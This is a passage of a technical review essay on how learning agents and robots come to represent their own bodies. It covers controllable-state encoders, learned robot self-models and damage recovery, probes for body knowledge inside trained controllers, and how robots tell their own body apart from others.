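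Comparing the two kinds of inverse model might help to draw that line. Islam and colleagues explain that when a robot hand grasps a block, a one-step inverse model can infer the action from the hand's successive joint positions alone. A multi-step model also needs information about the block. Whatever the one-step model needs is therefore more likely to belong to the body, though this model would miss some of the body's positions, as it did with the robot arm.

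A second agent that reacts to the first causes a similar problem. The eight other agents in Lamb and colleagues' mazes moved at random, which made them exogenous. Suppose instead that a follower copies each of the agent's moves one step later. The agent goes from the centre of the grid to column 2, row 2, as before. Its final position is the same whether it went left or down first, but the follower has by then copied the first move, so the follower's position shows which it was. An encoder that keeps the follower's position predicts the first move better, so the objective favours keeping it. The follower therefore meets the definition of controllable state, even though it has its own body and policy.

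The way researchers collect the data can cause the opposite confusion. If the agent tends to go left whenever the first lamp is on, the lamp predicts the agent's action, so training can lead the encoder to keep information about the lamp even though the agent cannot affect it. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem. Recordings of a skilled agent may not avoid it, because a skilled agent usually responds to its surroundings.

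The maximum number of steps, K, also matters. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found an error in Lamb and colleagues' proof, which had assumed that K need be no larger than the greatest number of steps required to get from any state to any other. One of their counterexamples has four states. From A, "left" leads to B and "right" leads to D. Both actions lead from B to C, and from C or D back to A. Three steps are enough to get from any state to any other.

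| Steps after A | Possible states if the first action was "left" | Possible states if the first action was "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D |
| 2 | C | A |
| 3 | A | B, D |
| 4 | B, D | A, C |

C and D never appear together in the first three rows, so the classifier doesn't need to distinguish them, and AC-State with K = 3 can give them the same code. The agent's choice at A affects which of the two it can reach, but the difference between C and D reveals that first action only after four steps, which is too late for the encoder to capture it. Levine and colleagues prove that a maximum of 2D² + D steps is always enough for states that can be told apart in this way, which is 21 steps when D = 3.

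The inverse model cannot tell some states apart at any K. If an agent on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step, it alternates between black and white. It can never reach squares of both colours from the same starting square in the same number of steps, so the inverse model may merge a black square with a white one. Levine and colleagues address this by adding a forward model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. In an image-based environment with this kind of alternation, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 runs, and the version with the forward model did so in 19. In an ordinary maze, both succeeded in all 20.

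Levine and colleagues call these failures edge cases. If the agent can stay put in even one state, K = D should be enough. In the 5-by-5 grid, the agent can stay put by walking into a wall, so a maximum of eight steps would be enough.

An environment can have more than one valid division into controllable and exogenous parts. Suppose a walker moves around a ring of 12 marks while a clock hand advances one mark at every step. The walker's next position relative to the marks depends only on its current position and its action. The same is true of its position relative to the hand. Either position could serve as the controllable state, so control alone does not determine which frame of reference to use for the agent's position.

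### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, August 2026) explains why accurate prediction is poor evidence that a world model represents the agent separately. It distinguishes three kinds of model by what they predict. An environment model predicts observations for any future sequence of actions, and an agent model predicts actions for any future sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that a particular agent and environment will produce together. Each model's state distinguishes between histories only where the difference matters for that model's predictions. A state sufficient for predicting observations may therefore lack information needed to predict the agent's actions.

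Their example is equivalent to a game with a hidden coin. At each step the agent either tosses the coin or leaves it alone, and then receives an unreliable reading of which side is up. If the agent leaves the coin alone, each new reading changes the probability of heads a little. An environment model must allow for any number of such readings, so it needs infinitely many states. But the agent follows a fixed routine and never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so a joint model of the agent and the coin needs only five states.

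A network trained on recordings of that agent could predict them perfectly using those five states. But the states would combine facts about the coin with facts about the agent's routine, and the network could not use them to predict what would happen if the agent left the coin alone ten times. A large world model trained on recorded behaviour could have the same limitation, with the recorded agents' habits mixed into its model of the world.

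Baltieri and colleagues provide definitions and proofs, and leave the analysis of trained networks to future work. Their distinction suggests a way to test whether a large world model represents the agent separately from the environment. Researchers could train the model on several agents that behave differently in the same environment, then give it histories from different agents that end with the environment in the same state. If the model represents the two separately, one part of its internal state should stay the same across these histories, and another part should change with the agent. Editing the second part should then change the actions the model predicts, but not the results it predicts for any given action.

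## Robots that learn models of their own bodies

Lamb and colleagues' encoder learned a robot arm's positions by separating what the arm controls from everything else. Other engineers train a model of the body directly. The robot moves and records its commands along with its sensor readings or camera images, and a program fits a model that predicts the readings or images from the commands. A planner then uses the model to choose movements. If the body later changes, the predictions stop matching the observations and the program refits the model. Because engineers build these self-models in, the open questions are how accurate the models are, how much data they need, and how much information about the body the engineers had to supply.

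### Choosing between candidate bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints but did not tell its program how the parts were connected. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then searched for 15 candidate bodies, which were simulated arrangements of limbs that each roughly explained the recorded tilt.

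To narrow down the candidates, the program looked for the movement for which their predictions differed most. Suppose two candidates predict tilts of 4 and 5 degrees when the robot lifts a front leg, but 2 and 12 degrees when it lifts a side leg. Lifting the side leg is more informative, because the measured tilt will be far from at least one of the predictions. The robot made the chosen movement, the program revised its candidates, and the cycle repeated until the robot had made 16 movements.

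Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared this with two versions that moved at random, running each version 30 times:

| | Movements chosen by disagreement | Random movements, refitting after each | Random movements, fitting once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Average error in the length of a damaged leg | 2.2 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.6 cm |

Choosing movements helped, but more than half the runs still ended with the wrong arrangement. The experimenters continued with the run whose candidate models agreed most, because models that agreed tended to be more accurate and the robot could measure agreement without outside help. The program used that run's best model to search for ways to move forward. Unlike random movements, the resulting gaits also moved the real robot forward, though not exactly as far as predicted.

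The robot then lost the lower part of one leg. Starting from its earlier model, the program inferred that the leg was shorter and found a new gait. This was easier because, after the damage, the program searched only over the lengths of the limbs and kept their arrangement fixed. Bongard told Scientific American that the aim was to recover with few physical trials, since a planetary rover that tried hundreds of thousands of movements might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

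### From the gripper to the whole body

Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) used a neural network to model the robot's body instead of a simulation of limbs. According to Columbia University's account of the work, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), an arm with four joints moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the model's predictions were within about 4 cm of the real arm.

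The arm then picked up objects and dropped them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the model alone. When the researchers replaced one of the arm's parts with a deformed one, the robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

A model that predicts only where the gripper will be can't tell the planner whether the elbow will hit something on the way. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, therefore trained a network to represent the space that the whole body takes up. The general idea is an occupancy field, a function

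O(x, θ)

that takes a point x in three-dimensional space and a list of joint angles θ, and gives the probability that the robot's body fills x when its joints are at θ. To draw the body in some posture, a program evaluates the function at many points and keeps those with a probability above 0.5.

Chen and colleagues' network gives a closely related quantity, the signed distance d(x, θ) from the point to the body's surface. It is positive outside the body, zero on the surface and negative inside. One way to turn it into a probability is

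O(x, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(x, θ)/τ))

which equals 0.5 on the surface. A larger τ makes the edge of the body more blurred.

To collect data, the researchers placed five depth cameras around an arm, one on each side and one above. The arm moved at random, and a program merged the five views into a single cloud of points on its surface. Recording 7,888 postures at about eight seconds each took more than 17 hours, and training took about another day. After that, the network needed only the joint angles to predict the body's shape, with an error of about 1% of the workspace. It also beat a baseline that looked up the recorded posture with the most similar joint angles, so it had done more than memorize examples.

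### Reaching and avoiding obstacles with a two-joint arm

A flat arm with two links shows how a planner can use such a field. Each link is 1 metre long and 10 cm thick. The shoulder is at the origin, θ_1 is the upper arm's angle above the horizontal, and θ_2 is the bend at the elbow. With θ_1 = 0° and θ_2 = 90°, the elbow is at (1, 0) and the hand is at (1, 1), so the forearm points straight up.

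Suppose the task is to touch the point (0.8, 0.5) with any part of the arm. The point is 20 cm to the left of the forearm's centre line, and so 15 cm from the forearm's surface. With τ = 5 cm, the occupancy field gives a probability of about 0.05 that the arm fills the point, and the planner has to raise that probability.

The nearest part of the arm is the middle of the forearm, which is half a metre above both joints. Turning either joint anticlockwise therefore moves it left by 0.5 metres per radian:

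∂d/∂θ_1 = ∂d/∂θ_2 = −0.5

By this estimate, turning both joints by 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) should close the 15 cm gap. But the links move along curves, so the turn leaves a gap of about 2.7 cm and raises the probability to 0.37. The program recalculates the gradient from the new posture and takes another step.

The program computes these gradients by backpropagation through the trained network. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the joint angles. Chen and colleagues started from thousands of different postures at once because a search that follows the gradient can get stuck.

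If the point is an obstacle, the arm can follow the gradient in the opposite direction to gain clearance. But suppose the hand has to stay at (1, 1) and a thin post stands at (1, 0.5). In the present posture, the forearm passes through the post. The arm could also reach (1, 1) with θ_1 = 90° and θ_2 = −90°, which puts the elbow at (0, 1) and leaves 45 cm between the arm and the post. A model of the hand alone can't distinguish the two postures because the hand is in the same place in both, but the occupancy field shows that the first collides with the post.

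Small steps along the gradient may not lead from one posture to the other. Chen and colleagues used the gradient to find a final posture, then used a standard planner (RRT*) to find a path to it. The planner tries many intermediate postures and rejects any in which the self-model predicts contact with the obstacle.

In 100 simulated tests, the arm had to touch a ball with its gripper without hitting a block 20 cm wide. The planner found 95 paths that it predicted would be collision-free, and 92 of them were. It took an average of 7.4 seconds to produce a path. The physical arm also performed the task in demonstrations, but the success rate comes from the simulation, where the camera data had almost no noise.

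Modelling the whole body also made the gripper's position easier to predict. Chen and colleagues took the part of the network that processes joint angles and trained two more layers on top of it to predict that position. The average error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for the same architecture trained from scratch.

### Detecting damage and refitting

Chen and colleagues' program first compares the predicted body with the observed one. If the error is much larger than before, the body has probably changed. The program then searches for the joint angles at which the predicted body best matches the observed one, and compares them with the angles it commanded.

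The experimenters tested this by unplugging one motor, which left its joint at 90 degrees. The search inferred an angle of about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. They also attached a plastic stick to the end of an intact arm. The inferred angles then matched the commands but the predicted shape was wrong, so the program attributed the error to a change in the body's shape. In each case, 50 new observations (less than 1% of the original training data) and about eight minutes of training were enough to update the model.

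The diagnosis works only because the engineers allowed for two kinds of fault and assumed that they would not occur together. A link that bends near a joint fits neither description well, because the inferred angle would follow the command but differ from it by a constant amount. Refitting the model does not require a diagnosis. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) tested refitting on this kind of damage by replacing one link of an arm with a bent copy and retraining the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. After retraining, the predicted shape matched the real arm again.

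A robot can't tell from a mismatch alone what has changed. If someone knocks its camera out of place, the images will also stop matching the predictions, and a program that treats the camera as fixed will distort its model of an undamaged body to compensate. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, finds that current safeguards mostly don't cover updates to the body model.

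### One ordinary camera

Hu, Lin and Lipson reduced the equipment to one fixed colour camera without depth sensing. They adapted an idea from neural radiance fields, networks that learn the three-dimensional shape of a scene from photographs taken at many angles. A fixed camera can capture an arm from many angles if the arm turns on its base, because the arm then looks the same as it would to a camera circling it.

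For any point in space, their network estimates a density σ, which is near 1 if the body fills the point and 0 if it does not, and a visibility α, which is 0 if another part of the body hides the point from the camera. To predict a pixel, the program follows the line of sight from the camera through 64 points and adds up

Σ_k σ_k α_k

Training compares the predicted image with the robot's silhouette. The network therefore learns a three-dimensional shape without depth measurements.

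The arm had four joints, and the dataset contained 12,000 images, 2,000 of them for testing. With the resulting model, the real arm moved its end along a spiral and around obstacles whose positions the planner was given in advance.

Hu, Lin and Lipson describe the method as free of prior knowledge about the robot's kinematics, but this is only partly true. They entered the rotations of the first two joints by hand, as a formula that turns each point before it reaches the network:

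x′ = (R_pitch(θ_2) R_yaw(θ_1))⁻¹ x

The network had to learn only the effects of the other two joints. The designers also supplied the camera's position. They painted the arm black and blue and placed it against a plain background so that a simple colour filter could pick it out.

In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested how far the method depends on such conditions. They repeated the original experiments with blurred or noisy images, and built a four-jointed arm that they filmed against cluttered, colourful backgrounds. Noise and blur made the predicted shapes and paths much worse, and the colour filter failed in cluttered scenes.

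Their remedy combines standard filters, one for each type of noise, with a second network that labels every pixel as robot or background. They report that this restores performance to nearly its original level. But the second network must be trained on images in which someone has already marked the robot, so the system's ability to work in an untidy room depends on its designers supplying information about what its body looks like. The method does not address scenes with several similar bodies.

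### Models with links and joints

An occupancy field shows whether some part of the robot fills a point, but not which part. In *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing*, Hu, Yu and Tan (2024) built a model that separates the robot's links. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as thousands of small coloured ellipsoids that a computer can render quickly. They first photographed a robot from many angles in a single posture and fitted the ellipsoids to the photographs. A program then grouped neighbouring ellipsoids into "bones", and a network learned how each bone turns and shifts when the joint angles change.

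If bone m has its centre at p_m, and the network predicts a rotation R_m and a shift t_m for it, an ellipsoid at μ moves to

Σ_m w_m (R_m(μ − p_m) + p_m + t_m)

where the weights w_m add up to 1 and are largest for the bones closest to the ellipsoid. This model needs no depth cameras and also captures the robot's colours and surface patterns. The designers still choose the number of bones. They used eight for a simulated arm with seven joints, and seven for a real arm with four joints and a large base.

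*Controlling diverse robots* takes another approach, which the full title describes: *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2024). A Jacobian field gives each point x on the robot a matrix J(x) that converts a small change in the motor commands, Δu, into the movement of that point:

Δx ≈ J(x) Δu

In the two-joint arm's first posture, the matrix for the middle of the forearm has the rows (−0.5, −0.5) and (1, 0). Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves that point 5 cm to the left and 10 cm up, while turning the elbow by the same amount moves it 5 cm straight left. The definition does not depend on links or joints, so it also applies to a soft body without them. The researchers used these fields to predict the motion of several robots and to control them from camera images.

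Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, went in the opposite direction and made the joints explicit. They kept the ellipsoids but described each joint by a screw axis, which is the line that the joint turns around or the direction in which it slides. The two-joint arm has two such axes, one through the shoulder and one through the elbow, both at right angles to the plane. To find where a link is, the program applies the movement of each joint in order, starting from the base:

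T(q) = exp(ξ_1 q_1) exp(ξ_2 q_2) … exp(ξ_n q_n)

Here q_j is the reading of joint j, ξ_j is a matrix describing its axis, and each factor is the movement one joint produces. Because the formula is ordinary geometry, the model also works at joint angles outside the range of its training data.

The model uses images to learn what the robot looks like and which ellipsoids belong to which link. The axes come from separate recordings of how the end of the arm moves, made with an external marker or a simulator while the robot moves one joint at a time. Chen and Tan supply the order in which the joints are connected, but not the manufacturer's description of the joints' positions.

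They tested the method on a real arm with six joints and compared it with a calibrated version of the arm's nominal model, which relies on geometry specified in advance:

| Test on the real arm | Self-model | Calibrated nominal model |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in predicting the end's position, 15 postures | 6.4 mm | 11.7 mm |
| Targets with a usable solution, out of 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Median error when reaching without feedback, 12 shared targets | 6.0 mm | 4.8 mm |

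The self-model predicted positions better in 13 of the 15 postures, but the nominal model was slightly more accurate when the arm reached for targets. The results show that a robot can learn a model about as good as an engineer's. They do not establish that either model is better for control, because the two used different programs to calculate joint angles and the samples are small. Marker feedback reduced the self-model's median reaching error from 6.2 to 4.3 mm across its 14 targets.

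### When a good image hides a wrong body

Chen and Tan also compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes, which were fitted to images in one model and to measured movements in the other. The models produced almost equally good images, with scores 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of image similarity, or about 13% in squared pixel error. But the model with axes fitted to images misplaced the end of the arm by 34.2 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the other. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score.

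The problem did not show up in the robot's own calculations either. With both models, the planner found joint angles that should have brought the arm to within about 0.03 mm of its target. When the arm carried out the movements, the average error was 7.6 mm with the image-fitted axes, which did not match the real arm, and 2.3 mm with the measured ones.

Some errors are hard to see in images because different movements can look alike. A smooth cylinder turning around its own axis looks the same throughout, so a camera provides almost no evidence of the turn. For three of the twelve joints of a simulated four-legged robot, the incorrect axes fitted the images better than the true ones.

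This weakens the evidence for earlier models tested mainly on images. Hu, Lin and Lipson measured accuracy only by comparing predicted and real silhouettes, a limitation they acknowledge. Their camera had a 42-degree field of view and stood a metre from the arm, so each pixel in a 100-by-100 image covered nearly 8 mm. The spiral and obstacle course show that the model was useful for control, but the image scores are not enough to determine how accurately it located the arm. Chen and colleagues' 2021 model has stronger support because they compared it with three-dimensional measurements and tested simulated movements for collisions.

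### Are these robots self-aware?

Lipson, who worked on the robots of 2006, 2019, 2021 and 2023, argues that self-awareness comes in degrees. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2019), he said it starts with trivial questions such as "Where is my hand going to move?", and that grander questions about oneself differ only in being about a more distant future. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), he calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", although he describes it as trivial compared with that of humans. He and Kwiatkowski conjecture that human self-awareness may have evolved because predicting one's own body is so useful.

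Other people reject the label. Mind Matters (2019), a commentary site, complained that a news story about the 2019 arm presented it both as already self-aware and as a sign that self-aware robots were coming. Gizmodo objected similarly to coverage of another robot, which had located a part in space from its reflection in a mirror. Gizmodo considered this sophisticated spatial software and nothing more. Dunham quotes a disclaimer from coverage of the 2006 robot: "We don't really think this is self-consciousness". A feature in The San Juan Daily Star raises the question of whether consciousness requires more than self-awareness.

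This dispute is partly about what "self-awareness" means. If it means making accurate predictions about one's own body and acting on them, these robots have some. But so does a factory robot that plans with a model written by an engineer, and few people would call that robot self-aware. For Lipson, it matters that the robot learns the model. Learning makes the robot more adaptable, but a learned model and an equally accurate hand-written one serve the same function when the robot plans a movement.

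A more specific objection is that nothing in these models marks the body as the robot's own. Chen and colleagues' network takes a point and some joint angles and outputs a distance. If engineers trained it on recordings of a different arm, it would model that arm just as well. It models the robot's own body because the engineers connected it to that robot's joint sensors and motors, and arranged the cameras or filtered the images so that only that robot appeared. The planner clearly uses the self-model, but the robot never had to identify which body was its own.

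## Body knowledge inside controllers trained only to act

Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict a robot's body. Most robot controllers have no such model. Training rewards them for walking or handling an object, so any knowledge of the body has to develop as they learn these tasks.

Where a controller stores knowledge of its body depends on whether that body changes. If every training episode uses the same legs and motors, the policy can store their properties in its weights, much as the blind agent trained in a single house stored the layout. If the body differs between episodes, the policy may need to infer the current body's properties from recent movements and keep the result in its memory. Engineers call this online system identification. This knowledge is also easier to study when the body changes, because if leg length is always the same, a probe could predict it correctly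 every time without using any information from the network.

### Inferring the body from its movements

Inference is possible because the same command has different effects in different bodies. If a motor of strength k receives a command for force F and has to move a mass m, the acceleration is

kF / m

Given the same command, a motor at 90% strength moving 9 kg and a motor at 110% strength moving 11 kg produce the same acceleration. A controller can infer the ratio of strength to mass (k/m) from the movement, but not either quantity separately, and it needs only the ratio to choose how hard to drive the motor. It can therefore learn something useful about its body without learning the individual facts an engineer would list.

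*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) trained an LSTM policy to turn and flip a cube with a humanoid hand in simulation, where the physics varied between episodes. The researchers then trained a non-linear probe to predict from the LSTM's state whether a physical quantity was above or below its average. The probe was close to chance at the start of an episode, but within ten seconds its accuracy was more than 80% for the cube's size. For the cube's mass, it reached only 50–60%. Training never gave the policy these values or rewarded it for storing them.

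The researchers also probed for gravity and for the length of a simulation step. All four quantities describe the object or the simulated world, not the hand. The evidence about the hand comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers disabled a random joint after the tenth flip of the cube. Failures became much more common, then gradually rarer, although the policy's weights did not change. Wiping the LSTM's state at the same point made the next flip slower, so the policy evidently uses its memory. But no probe tested whether that memory identified the broken joint. The policy might have stored which finger no longer bent, or only a tendency to avoid movements that had just failed.

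In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) looked for information about the body in LSTM policies trained to walk with a simulated version of Cassie, a two-legged robot. They rewarded the policies for following a reference gait. While training some of the policies, they varied 61 physical properties between episodes, including the mass and damping of the joints and the centre of mass of the pelvis. A decoder then estimated these properties from the LSTM's state.

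The decoder located the pelvis's centre of mass along the front-to-back axis with an average error of 1.77 mm for policies trained on varying bodies and 2.99 mm for policies trained on a single body. The single-body policies had never needed this information but still encoded much of it, presumably in leftover traces of recent movement. For most other properties, varied training gave no advantage. Siekmann and colleagues suggest that the policies learned a gait that tolerated different joint masses and damping, which made estimating them unnecessary. The centre of mass varied too widely for one gait to suit every case.

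The policy in *LocoFormer* (2025) controls legged and wheeled robots that it never trained on, copes with motor failures and added weight, and improves after falling in earlier attempts. This adaptive behaviour is hard to interpret because the policy may identify each body, or it may rely partly on responses that work for many bodies. Its improvement after a fall suggests that it retains something from experience, but not necessarily a description of the body.

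*RAPTOR* (2025) describes a policy trained by imitation, not directly by reward, on 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors). A linear probe on the policy's recurrent state predicted each drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the same kind of ratio as k/m above. The probe explained 95% of the variation between drones (R² = 0.95). However, R² measures improvement over always guessing the average, and a probe on an untrained recurrent network might also beat that baseline.

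### An estimate that engineers trained for

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), gave a four-legged robot a separate module for estimating its circumstances. In simulation, they described those circumstances by a list e of 17 numbers. Three give the mass of a load and its position on the robot, twelve give the strengths of the motors, and the other two give the ground's friction and height. An encoder μ compresses the list to eight numbers, z, and the policy π uses these together with the robot's current state x_t and its previous action:

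z = μ(e)

a_t = π(x_t, a_(t-1), z)

Reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together, so the walking reward determined which information the eight numbers in z kept. A real robot has no access to e, so Kumar and colleagues trained an adaptation module to predict z from the last half-second of states and actions, minimizing the squared error. The module's estimate is built-in, but the reward shaped z itself.

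In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with the module and 52.1% without it. When the policy received the true z, it succeeded in 76.2%. A version built to estimate all 17 physical numbers succeeded in only 56.5%, which fits the idea that a controller needs the combined effect of these properties more than their individual values. The physical robot could carry 12 kg, about its own weight. Without the module, it stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kg, though it rarely fell.

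The policy clearly uses the estimate, but the estimate mixes information about the body and the ground. When the robot stepped onto oily plastic, two of the estimate's eight numbers changed and stayed different while the surface remained slippery. The experiment does not show whether a weaker motor would have changed the same two numbers. Varying friction and motor strength separately would show whether the estimate distinguishes a slippery floor from a weak motor.

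| Controller | Quantity decoded or estimated | What it describes | Did training target the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Cube size and mass, gravity, time step | Object and simulated world | No |
| Cassie | Centre of mass of the pelvis | Body | No |
| Quadrotor | Thrust-to-weight ratio | Body | No, the policy learned by imitation |
| Four-legged robot | Eight-number summary of load, motors and ground | Body and surroundings together | Yes, in the adaptation module |

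### A group of units that persists across tasks

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, propose looking for a robot's representation of its body in whatever changes least in its network as its task changes. They reason that a robot has the same body in every task, so a reusable representation of that body should survive when the robot learns something new.

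They trained a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints to walk forward, then to turn on the spot ("wiggle"), then to hop ("bob"), and repeated the cycle 50 times. Only the reward changed between phases. Each phase started with the policy weights from the previous one and normally ended when performance levelled off. The policy had two hidden layers of 150 units and no recurrent memory, so any lasting knowledge of the body had to be in its weights.

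To compare the policies, the experimenters ran them all on the same recorded robot states. Within each layer, they linked two units if the absolute cosine similarity of their activity was at least 0.70. Units connected by a chain of links formed a group. The experimenters called the largest group the "self" and pooled all the other active units as the "task" part.

A program then matched each unit with a counterpart in the policy for another behaviour, choosing the matches that made activity as similar as possible overall. For each matched set of units, the persistence score is

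p = (activity similarity + connectivity similarity) / 2

Connectivity here means how a unit's activity correlates with other units' activity, not the weights between them. For example, a unit with an activity similarity of 0.9 and a connectivity similarity of 0.7 scores 0.8, which counts as a 20% change.

The "task" part changed by an average of 16.9 percentage points more than the "self" group across 916 switches between behaviours in ten independent runs. The "self" group grew during early training, then levelled off at about 80 units in the first layer and 30 in the second. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report a very small p-value but caution that switches within a run are not independent. The number of runs is therefore a better guide to the sample size than the number of switches.

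Control networks were each trained on only one behavior (walking, wiggling or bobbing) for the same number of phases. The largest group persisted barely more than the rest in their first layers, and the difference was at most modest in their second layers. The largest groups in the walking networks were also small. Long training alone therefore does not produce the pattern.

The same analysis showed a gap in a six-legged robot with 18 joints, across six runs. It also showed a gap in a simulated arm that learned sequences of three to five tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, with three runs for each of four task sets. The threshold for linking units was 0.55 for the six-legged robot and 0.9 for the arm. For the four-legged robot, the gap persisted across a wide range of thresholds and collapsed only at about 0.95 and above.

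Part of the gap may come from the matching procedure. A unit in a large group with similar activity has more potential counterparts in the next policy than a unit with unusual activity, so the large group could score higher even if its units had exchanged roles. The six-legged robot is some evidence that group size isn't the whole explanation, because its gap was larger in the second layer even though its "self" group was larger in the first. Comparing groups of equal size and internal similarity would be a better test.

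### Freezing and damaging the group

The persistence score only describes activity, so the experimenters also intervened on the four-legged robot's network. In one test, they froze units while the policy learned its next behaviour. In another, they replaced units' learned weights with random ones of a similar scale before that learning began. They compared interventions of equal size on the "self" group and the "task" part.

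| Test | Matched comparisons | Predicted result | Median advantage, as a share of the evaluation period | Resampled comparisons in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 594 | Freezing "self" units does less harm | 1.6% | 92.7% |
| Damage | 504 | Damaging "task" units does less harm | 0.6% | 91.3% |

Both results are in the predicted direction, but the effects are small and the resampling support is below the conventional 95%. The mean advantage in the damage test was 2.6%, so a minority of large differences probably accounts for much of that advantage.

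The freezing result is also close to what we would expect from the group's definition, since freezing units that change little during learning should have little effect. The damage test is more informative because it suggests that the next behaviour relies more on the "self" group than on other units. But any part of the network that several behaviours share would give the same result, whether or not it represents the body.

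### The body is not the only constant

The robot's body stayed the same across the three behaviours, but so did its sensors, the order and scale of its 48 input numbers, the flat ground, gravity and the simulator's rules for contact. The rewards also overlapped, since wiggling and bobbing both carried penalties for sideways drift and jerky movement, and the walking reward discouraged large or rapidly changing forces. A persistent group could filter noisy inputs or produce smooth commands without containing a model of the legs.

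The group is larger in the first layer, which fits this simpler explanation because that layer receives the inputs directly. Image classifiers trained on different tasks also tend to share early units, which detect edges, and those units do not represent a self.

The arm gives another reason for doubt, because the persistence gap appeared even though the controller had little need to model most of the arm's body. The controller received 12 numbers, which in that benchmark give the positions of the gripper and nearby objects but not the angles of the arm's joints. It produced four numbers, which move and close the gripper.

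Jhunjhunwala and colleagues dispute the suggestion that the group is just a generic backbone shared by the tasks. They argue that units active together across all the behaviours do not encode the output of any one behaviour, and so probably help coordinate a "body-centered representation" of the robot's state and dynamics. They also stress that the group formed under changing tasks and not in the single-task controls.

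Their argument is evidence that the group is not specific to one task, but a shared backbone would not be either. The controls rule out a by-product of long training, but they also raise a difficulty for the body interpretation. A robot that only walks has the same legs as one that also hops, and its network needs information about how they respond. If the group holds knowledge of the body, the walking robot's network should have that knowledge too, perhaps mixed with its knowledge of walking. The experimenters had therefore expected single-task networks to form one large group, but they formed small ones.

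### Changing the body and keeping the tasks

The missing control would change the robot's body between phases while its task stayed the same. For example, the experimenters could lengthen the lower legs or move weight to one side, keeping the eight joints and the 48 inputs so that the same network could still control the robot. They could also change other constants one at a time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

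| Change between phases | Group represents the body | Group processes inputs | Group represents the simulator's physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | Group persists | Group persists | Group persists |
| New leg length or weight distribution | Group changes | Group mostly persists | Group mostly persists |
| New order or scale of inputs | Group recovers its earlier activity | Group changes | Group recovers its earlier activity |
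| New friction or gravity | Group mostly persists | Group mostly persists | Group changes |

The published experiments test only the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. In practice, the patterns would be less clean, because longer legs also change the robot's inputs and the forces on it. A useful test would check whether a new body disrupts the "self" group more than it disrupts the other units, and more than a comparable change in friction does.

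The supplement does not fill this gap. The six-legged robot and the arm each kept the same body throughout training. The experimenters also built a physical four-legged robot with different dimensions, but it replayed joint movements recorded in simulation, so the network never controlled a new body. They leave joint damage, friction changes and robots with reconfigured bodies to future work.

Researchers have already trained single policies, such as *LocoFormer*, on many bodies with the same general task. But a policy with a memory might adapt to a new body by updating its recurrent state without changing its weights. The control would therefore be easiest to interpret in the original network, which has no recurrent memory and would have to change its weights to learn about longer legs.

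## How a robot finds its own body among others

Lipson's robots learned their self-models alone in front of the camera, or with filters that removed everything else from the image. In a room with a second robot or a person, the program has to identify which visible body is the robot's own before it can learn what that body looks like, but identifying the body seems to require already having a model of its appearance.

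A robot can identify its own body by comparing its joint sensor readings with the movements it sees. The sensors measure only the robot's own posture, so only its own body changes consistently with their readings. Suppose the elbow sensor reads 20 degrees, then 70, then 20 again, while the other joints stay still. Body A's arm is nearly straight, then bent, then nearly straight again. Body B's arm is bent, still bent, then straight. B looked different at two moments when the sensor gave the same reading, so B is probably not the robot. The robot can work this out without knowing how long its arm is or what 20 degrees looks like.

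Infants seem to use a similar cue. *Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) describes an experiment in which five-month-olds wore socks with luminous dots and saw only the dots on a screen. They could distinguish their own leg movements from a recording of another infant's.

### Matching the timing of movement

The simplest comparison uses only whether the robot's motors are running and whether something in view is moving. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, used this comparison on Nico, a humanoid upper body with one arm. For each object in view, their program compared three explanations: it is the robot itself, another animate being, or something inanimate.

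Let Φ_t record whether the motors are running in frame t, and M_t whether the object is moving. The "self" explanation has the likelihood

Π_t P(M_t | Φ_t)

which is the product, over all frames, of the probability of what the camera saw given what the motors were doing. The "animate other" explanation uses the same probabilities but treats the motor activity as hidden, so the program has to infer when the other being started and stopped. The "inanimate" explanation gives motion the same small probability in every frame.

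The robot Nico watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. By then, the program had learned that the arm appeared to move in 73% of frames when the motors were running and 11% when they were not. The figure for inanimate objects was 2%.

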